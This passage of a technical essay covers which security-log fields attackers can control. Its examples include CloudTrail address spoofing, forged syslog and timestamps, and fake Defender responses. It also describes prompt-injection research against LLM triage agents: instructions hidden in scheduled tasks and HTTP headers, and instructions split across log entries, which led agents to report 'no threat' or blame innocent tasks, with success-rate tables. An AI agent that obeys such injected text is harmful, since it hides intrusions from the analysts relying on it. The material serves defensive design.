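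The technique probably still works. AWS's *Use VPC condition keys to control federated access* lists the caller's private address as the one available for requests through a VPC endpoint. Livneh (2025), in *Source IP Spoofing in Cloud Logs*, retested the technique and rated it "feasible but detectable" in AWS and "mostly a no-op" in Azure. The talk's abstract gives a facepalm emoji instead of a written rating for Google's cloud.

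AWS's access policies handle the problem better than CloudTrail does because they keep public and private caller addresses under separate names, while CloudTrail puts both in sourceIPAddress. Khanashvili confirmed that a forged address doesn't satisfy a policy that allows only certain public addresses. An attacker can still choose at most 32 bits of sourceIPAddress, so the field stays in the middle tier and only its truthfulness mark changes. A team that recorded only tiers would therefore have nothing to correct.

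Khanashvili's repair was to check vpcEndpointId, then the only trace of the technique in the log. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* now also lists vpcEndpointAccountId, which identifies the account that owns the endpoint. With it, a parser can separate three cases:

- If the record has no endpoint, AWS saw the connection come from the recorded address.
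- If the endpoint belongs to the company, the address belongs to a machine in the company's own private network.
- If the endpoint belongs to anyone else, the owner of that network chose the address, and no rule should rely on it.

Requests from AWS's own services need an exception, because their endpoint fields usually contain "AWS Internal" or the service's name. A company can also use three AWS policy conditions to refuse requests that don't come through endpoints owned by a particular account or organisation, although not all services supported these conditions when AWS described them in a blog post (AWS, 2025).

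### Times and names that the sender supplies

Syslog has the same weakness in a simpler form. In Casey's demonstration, a local user could fake every part of an entry except the machine's name. When machines send syslog messages over a network, the sender fills in that name too. The current standard, RFC 5424, allows a hostname of up to 255 visible ASCII characters, a capacity of about 1,670 bits. Anyone who controls a machine that can reach the log collector can send it entries with another machine's name and a false date.

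The collector should store the time it received each message and the sender identity it verified, alongside the time and identity the sender reported. A client certificate on an encrypted connection is good evidence of identity. The source address is weaker evidence, particularly over UDP, where a sender can forge the address because the protocol doesn't require a reply.

CloudTrail's eventTime is safer because it comes from the clock of the AWS machine that handled the request. But it records when a request finished, which can mislead readers about sequence: a slow request can appear after a quick one that started later. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* also warns that events in log files aren't in any particular order, so software should sort the records before a model infers what caused what.

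A SIEM has to choose between event time and arrival time whenever a rule searches a recent period. Suppose a rule runs every five minutes and looks for events dated within the last five. An attacker who sets a compromised machine's clock back by a day will never trigger it. Searching by arrival time closes that gap, but then an hour of logs arriving together after a network fault looks like a sudden burst of activity. It is better to select records by arrival time, count and order them by event time, and raise an alert when the delay

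$$d = t_{\text{arrival}} - t_{\text{event}}$$

is unusual for that source. If a machine's logs normally arrive within 60 seconds, an attacker who wants to avoid this alert can choose among about 60 one-second values, or 6 bits.

An alert on delayed records will also fire when no attacker caused the delay. CloudTrail marks some of these delays with an addendum field. That field can also correct a value in an earlier record, so a SIEM that never applies the corrections will keep some values that AWS has withdrawn.

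Attackers can control a file's creation time because Windows lets programs set it. They use this to make new malware look as old as the files around it. When a parser copies the creation time into a general "timestamp" column, it looks as reliable as a time read from a clock. Sysmon can log changes to the creation time, with the old and new values. The Windows file system also keeps a second set of times that programs can't set as easily. Examiners compare the two sets, but ordinary copying and moving can also make them differ.

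### When the attacker takes over a host

Most of the tables classify fields by how far an outside attacker can control them. An intruder who takes over a machine can change the values its sensor reports, so the table's tiers are then out of date for that machine.

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint runs an agent on each machine, which reports to a cloud service and requests commands from it. InfoGuard Labs' *Analyzing and Breaking Defender for Endpoint's Cloud Communication* (2025) showed that some of the service's endpoints ignored the authentication tokens in these requests. An attacker who knew the machine's ID and the organisation's ID could receive a command by requesting it before the agent did. Any ordinary user on the machine could read both IDs, and an attacker who had them no longer needed access to the machine.

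He could then forge three kinds of answer:

- **Isolation status.** An analyst orders Defender to cut a machine off from the network. The attacker intercepts the command and replies that the machine is already isolated. Microsoft's portal then shows it as isolated while it stays connected.
- **Live Response results.** An analyst runs a command on the machine remotely, and the attacker returns invented output.
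- **Investigation packages.** An analyst requests a bundle of evidence, and the attacker uploads his own files, possibly malicious ones for the analyst to open.

The tiering procedure classifies the isolation status as a client-supplied value, although it appears system-generated in the portal. Even if the value were perfectly authenticated, it would depend on an agent running on the attacker's machine.

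InfoGuard Labs reported the flaws in July 2025. By its account, Microsoft rated them low severity and had not committed to a fix by 10 October, although the server had started to throttle requests to one of the affected addresses. The rating makes some sense if only new access counts, because the attacker must already have been on the machine. It is hard to accept for an incident response team, which needs these answers because an attacker has been there.

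The team can check the isolation status against data that doesn't come from the host. If the company's DNS server logs a query from the host five minutes after its supposed isolation, the portal is probably wrong.

A sensor can also report accurately and still pass on text that an attacker wrote. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, presented at Black Hat Asia 2026, Nakajima connected a language-model agent to Velociraptor, a tool for collecting forensic evidence from machines. On a compromised Windows computer, he put instructions in the arguments of a scheduled task. Velociraptor reported the task accurately, and the agent followed the instructions. In one demonstration the agent reported no threat, and in another it flagged a legitimate Microsoft Edge update task as malicious and invented reasons. An outsider can't write scheduled tasks, so a table that rates fields by what outsiders can write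 would have let this text through.

The agent was also exposed when it looked up a suspicious web server. The server's reply contained instructions in a header, so the enrichment step itself brought in the attacker's text.

Nakajima measured how often the "no threat" attack worked, with 50 trials for each combination of model and prompt:

| Prompt | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
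|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed JSON form | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual request | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

He concludes that strict JSON output reduces success to about 0% across the models, but the 12% result shows that this is an overstatement. Zero successes in 50 trials is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Format wasn't the only difference between the prompts, because the JSON prompt also set out the steps and named signs of suspicious activity to look for. The injected text demanded a fixed sentence that didn't fit the JSON format, so text requesting a false verdict in that format might succeed more often. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, some attacks still succeeded about a third of the time when the answers were restricted.

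Limiting Velociraptor's permissions stopped the agent from running the attacker's commands, but Nakajima acknowledges that it did not stop the agent from hiding evidence or blaming the wrong task. His checklist for human reviewers has a similar gap. Reviewers check whether the answer has the right format, contains suspicious commands or goes outside the expected scope, but a false "no threat detected" can pass all of these checks. To catch it, the reviewer needs to see the list of tasks or evidence from another machine.

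An attacker can change position without compromising a host. According to Shah, attackers can also get text into cloud logs by contributing to a company's build system or through the output of malicious software components. Someone who can do neither one day may be able to the next, after an update to a component the company uses.

### Limits that fail in combination

Neaves split his request between two fields of one event. Karanjai and colleagues used their LogInject framework to split instructions across several log entries, so that a filter checking one entry at a time never receives a complete instruction. They call this Context Stitching and report a 76.4% success rate, compared with an average of 83.4% for their baseline attacks. If the two figures are comparable, splitting lowers the success rate by only 7 percentage points. The 8.4% success rate that remained after layered defences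 may not apply to split instructions, so a team should test those separately.

The idea also appears outside logs. *PIArena* (2026), a general platform for testing prompt injection, includes a strategy that divides a document into four or five segments and spreads the injected task among them, disguised as formatting notes.

Limiting each field separately is the wrong control because capacity adds up across fields and records. With 200 records, each containing four free-text fields limited to 20 characters, an attacker who can generate all the records can write up to 16,000 characters. A team that has to show text should remove repeated values, then apply a single limit to the text in the whole prompt.

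Shah's results suggested giving the filter each value separately, because log formatting around an injection helped to hide it, but Context Stitching exploits this separation. The filter should probably run twice, once on each value and once on all the attacker-written values from one client, joined together without the formatting. An attacker can still spread the pieces over several clients, which is another reason to prefer placeholders. An attacker can also combine features computed from hidden text across records, but a model can't read a sequence of browser names as a sentence without instructions for decoding it.

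Size limits can also remove evidence. CloudTrail truncates most oversized fields, but when requestParameters exceeds 100 KB, it normally omits all of the content. An attacker might be able to hide the details of a request by padding it, if the service accepts one that large. A SIEM should flag events with missing parameters for closer review.

### Steering with events instead of text

Removing all the text still leaves an attacker with some control over what a model or a rule receives. *NLLog* (2026) describes a system that converts each log template into a fixed sentence and masks highly variable values such as addresses. An attacker can't write in those sentences, but he can decide which of them appear, how often and in what order, by provoking the events behind them. With K templates to choose from, n events can carry at most

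$$n \log_2 K$$

bits. For the 84 templates that Pasquini and colleagues derived for SocialNet, that comes to 6.4 bits per event, about the same as one character of text. An outsider can trigger only some of the templates, and the result doesn't spell anything. He can still make a busy attack look like a broken web page by requesting enough missing pages.

Thresholds are easier to exploit. Suppose a rule fires after five failed logins to one account in ten minutes. An attacker who knows this can try four passwords every ten minutes, or 576 a day, without triggering it. If the rule counts in fixed ten-minute blocks, the attacker can make eight attempts within seconds, four just before a block ends and four just after. A second rule that fires at 50 failures a day limits the attacker to 49 a day.

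He can also trigger the alert whenever he chooses, perhaps just before he attacks something else, with five quick failures against Okafor's account. Karanjai and colleagues tested four attack goals, one of which was generating false positives. If a team can review 200 alerts a day and an attacker adds 2,000 decoys, an analyst picking alerts at random has about a 10% chance of reaching the real one. Grouping alerts by rule and target before picking helps a lot when the decoys repeat, but less when the attacker varies the target.

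Grouping by source address can be unreliable because, as Datadog Security Labs' *Challenges with IP spoofing in cloud environments* points out, an attacker who can forge his apparent address can change it freely. That undermines rate limits and "impossible travel" alerts, which fire when one account seems to log in from two distant places in a short time.

Volume also affects how software divides logs for a model. The evaluation in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) splits each log into fixed-size chunks of consecutive lines, each within 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The model examines each chunk separately. If a line takes 100 tokens, a chunk holds at most 1,280 lines. In a deployed system built this way, an attacker could separate two steps of an attack by sending about 1,300 harmless requests between them. Overlapping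 the chunks wouldn't help much, because the attacker could send more requests. Dividing the log by correlation key instead of position would keep the two steps together, as long as both had the same key.

### Distrusting almost everything

After enough cases like these, a team may decide to mark nearly every field attacker-written. Nobody can call that unsafe, but it makes the table useless. A rough way to see this is to calculate how much information an average label carries:

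$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A tier label carries an average of 1.58 bits of information when fields are spread evenly over three tiers, but 0.32 bits when 95% of fields are in the bottom tier, 4% in the middle and 1% at the top.

The rules attached to the tiers cause the practical trouble. If no response may act on an attacker-written field and every field is attacker-written, no response can run. Engineers then write exceptions, probably in a hurry and for the fields they need most, and these unexamined exceptions become the classification actually used.

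Overprotecting fields also destroys evidence. CloudTrail, for example, hides the usernames an attacker guessed. A model would lose even more, because a length limit strict enough to exclude Pandey and Bhujang's shortest injections would leave it very little of a URI to analyse.

Three habits keep the bottom tier from filling up. The team should record why each field is distrusted, naming the input that reaches it, and set a review date for fields distrusted only by default. It can also replay old incidents with the distrusted fields hidden. The incidents that its rules and models then miss show where a more careful classification would help.

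### New fields in old records

AWS gives each CloudTrail record a version number and raises the second part of it when it adds a field. Applications can ignore new fields to stay compatible. This is sensible for a parser, but it also means that nothing breaks when a record contains a field that nobody has classified.

Two additions show that a new field can include values an attacker could set. Version 1.08 introduced tlsDetails, which describes the encrypted connection. Most of its values are technical, such as the protocol version and the cipher, but one is a host name that the client provides. A team that trusted the whole group because it looked like measurements would have trusted that host name too. Version 1.11 introduced eventContext, which appears only if the customer switches it on. It can include the tags attached to resources and users, so anyone with permission to tag a resource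 can put text in it.

Watching the version number isn't enough, because AWS leaves it unchanged when it introduces a new type of event with the same structure. A setting can also change how much a field can hold without changing the schema. CloudTrail normally truncates userAgent at 1 KB, close to the 1,000 characters assumed earlier. In a data store set to accept events of up to 1 MB, CloudTrail truncates the field only if the whole event exceeds 1 MB, so the practical limit is the longest value AWS's servers accept in a request.

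The fix is to compare the fields in each day's records with the tier table, using full names such as tlsDetails.clientProvidedHostHeader so that a new value can't inherit its parent's tier. Unknown fields are untrusted by default. The software that builds prompts should copy only fields listed in the table, because software that copies everything except a list of banned fields will let each new one through. Some new fields are useful, such as vpcEndpointAccountId, without which the check on source addresses would be much clumsier.

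### Tiers that depend on the state of the host

To account for compromised sensors, a team can give each field two sets of marks, one for a host in its normal state and one for a suspect host, and let software switch between them. Classifying every field only for the worst case, in which the attacker controls the host, makes less sense because the team would again end up distrusting everything.

The switch should apply from the earliest time the attacker might have taken control, not from when somebody noticed. Records that reached the SIEM before then keep their normal marks. The SIEM has to use arrival time for this comparison, because an attacker on the host can backdate new records.

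For the invented login, the table shows which beliefs a team could no longer rely on if it began to suspect the web server, and where it could look for evidence instead.

| Field | Belief that is no longer safe | Record from outside the server |
|---|---|---|
| Event ID | This is an original, unaltered record | The SIEM's own record number and stored copy |
| Sensor timestamp | The request arrived at 09:14:22 | The time the SIEM received the record |
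| Source address | The server had a connection from 203.0.113.45 | The firewall's connection log |
| User agent | A client sent this text | The proxy's log, if there is a proxy |
| Attempted username | A client typed "m.okafor" | The log of a separate login service |
| Status code | The server refused the login | The log of a separate login service |

A missing record also loses its meaning, since an attacker who controls the server can simply stop it from sending some.

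When an attacker is on the server, limits on a field's text capacity are more reliable than its truthfulness. If the SIEM's parser accepts only valid IPv4 addresses in the source address column, he still can't put more than 32 bits there. The event ID has no format check because nobody thought it needed one, so he could fill it with a paragraph. The SIEM should check the format of system-generated fields too. Requiring the event ID to be "evt-" followed by five digits would limit him to 100,000 values, or about 17 bits.

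Any credible sign can make a host suspect, but only a rebuild or an examination from outside should return it to normal. The host's own sensor must not be able to clear it. An attacker may try to make many healthy hosts look suspect. The harm stays small if marking a host as suspect only adds a requirement for a second source, and doesn't delete evidence or disconnect machines by itself.

The second source must be one the attacker can't alter with the access he already has. For example, AWS lets a company log the calls that pass through its own endpoints as network activity events, though this logging is off by default. Once it is on, a request that CloudTrail attributes to the company's endpoint should have a matching event in that second log.

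However, a missing match doesn't prove forgery. When Varonis researched these logs, they didn't record anonymous requests, a gap that may since have closed. A team can find such gaps in advance by sending harmless requests of each kind and checking that both logs record them. After that, a disagreement between the two sources should raise its own alert, and the SIEM should keep both values until someone finds out which is wrong.
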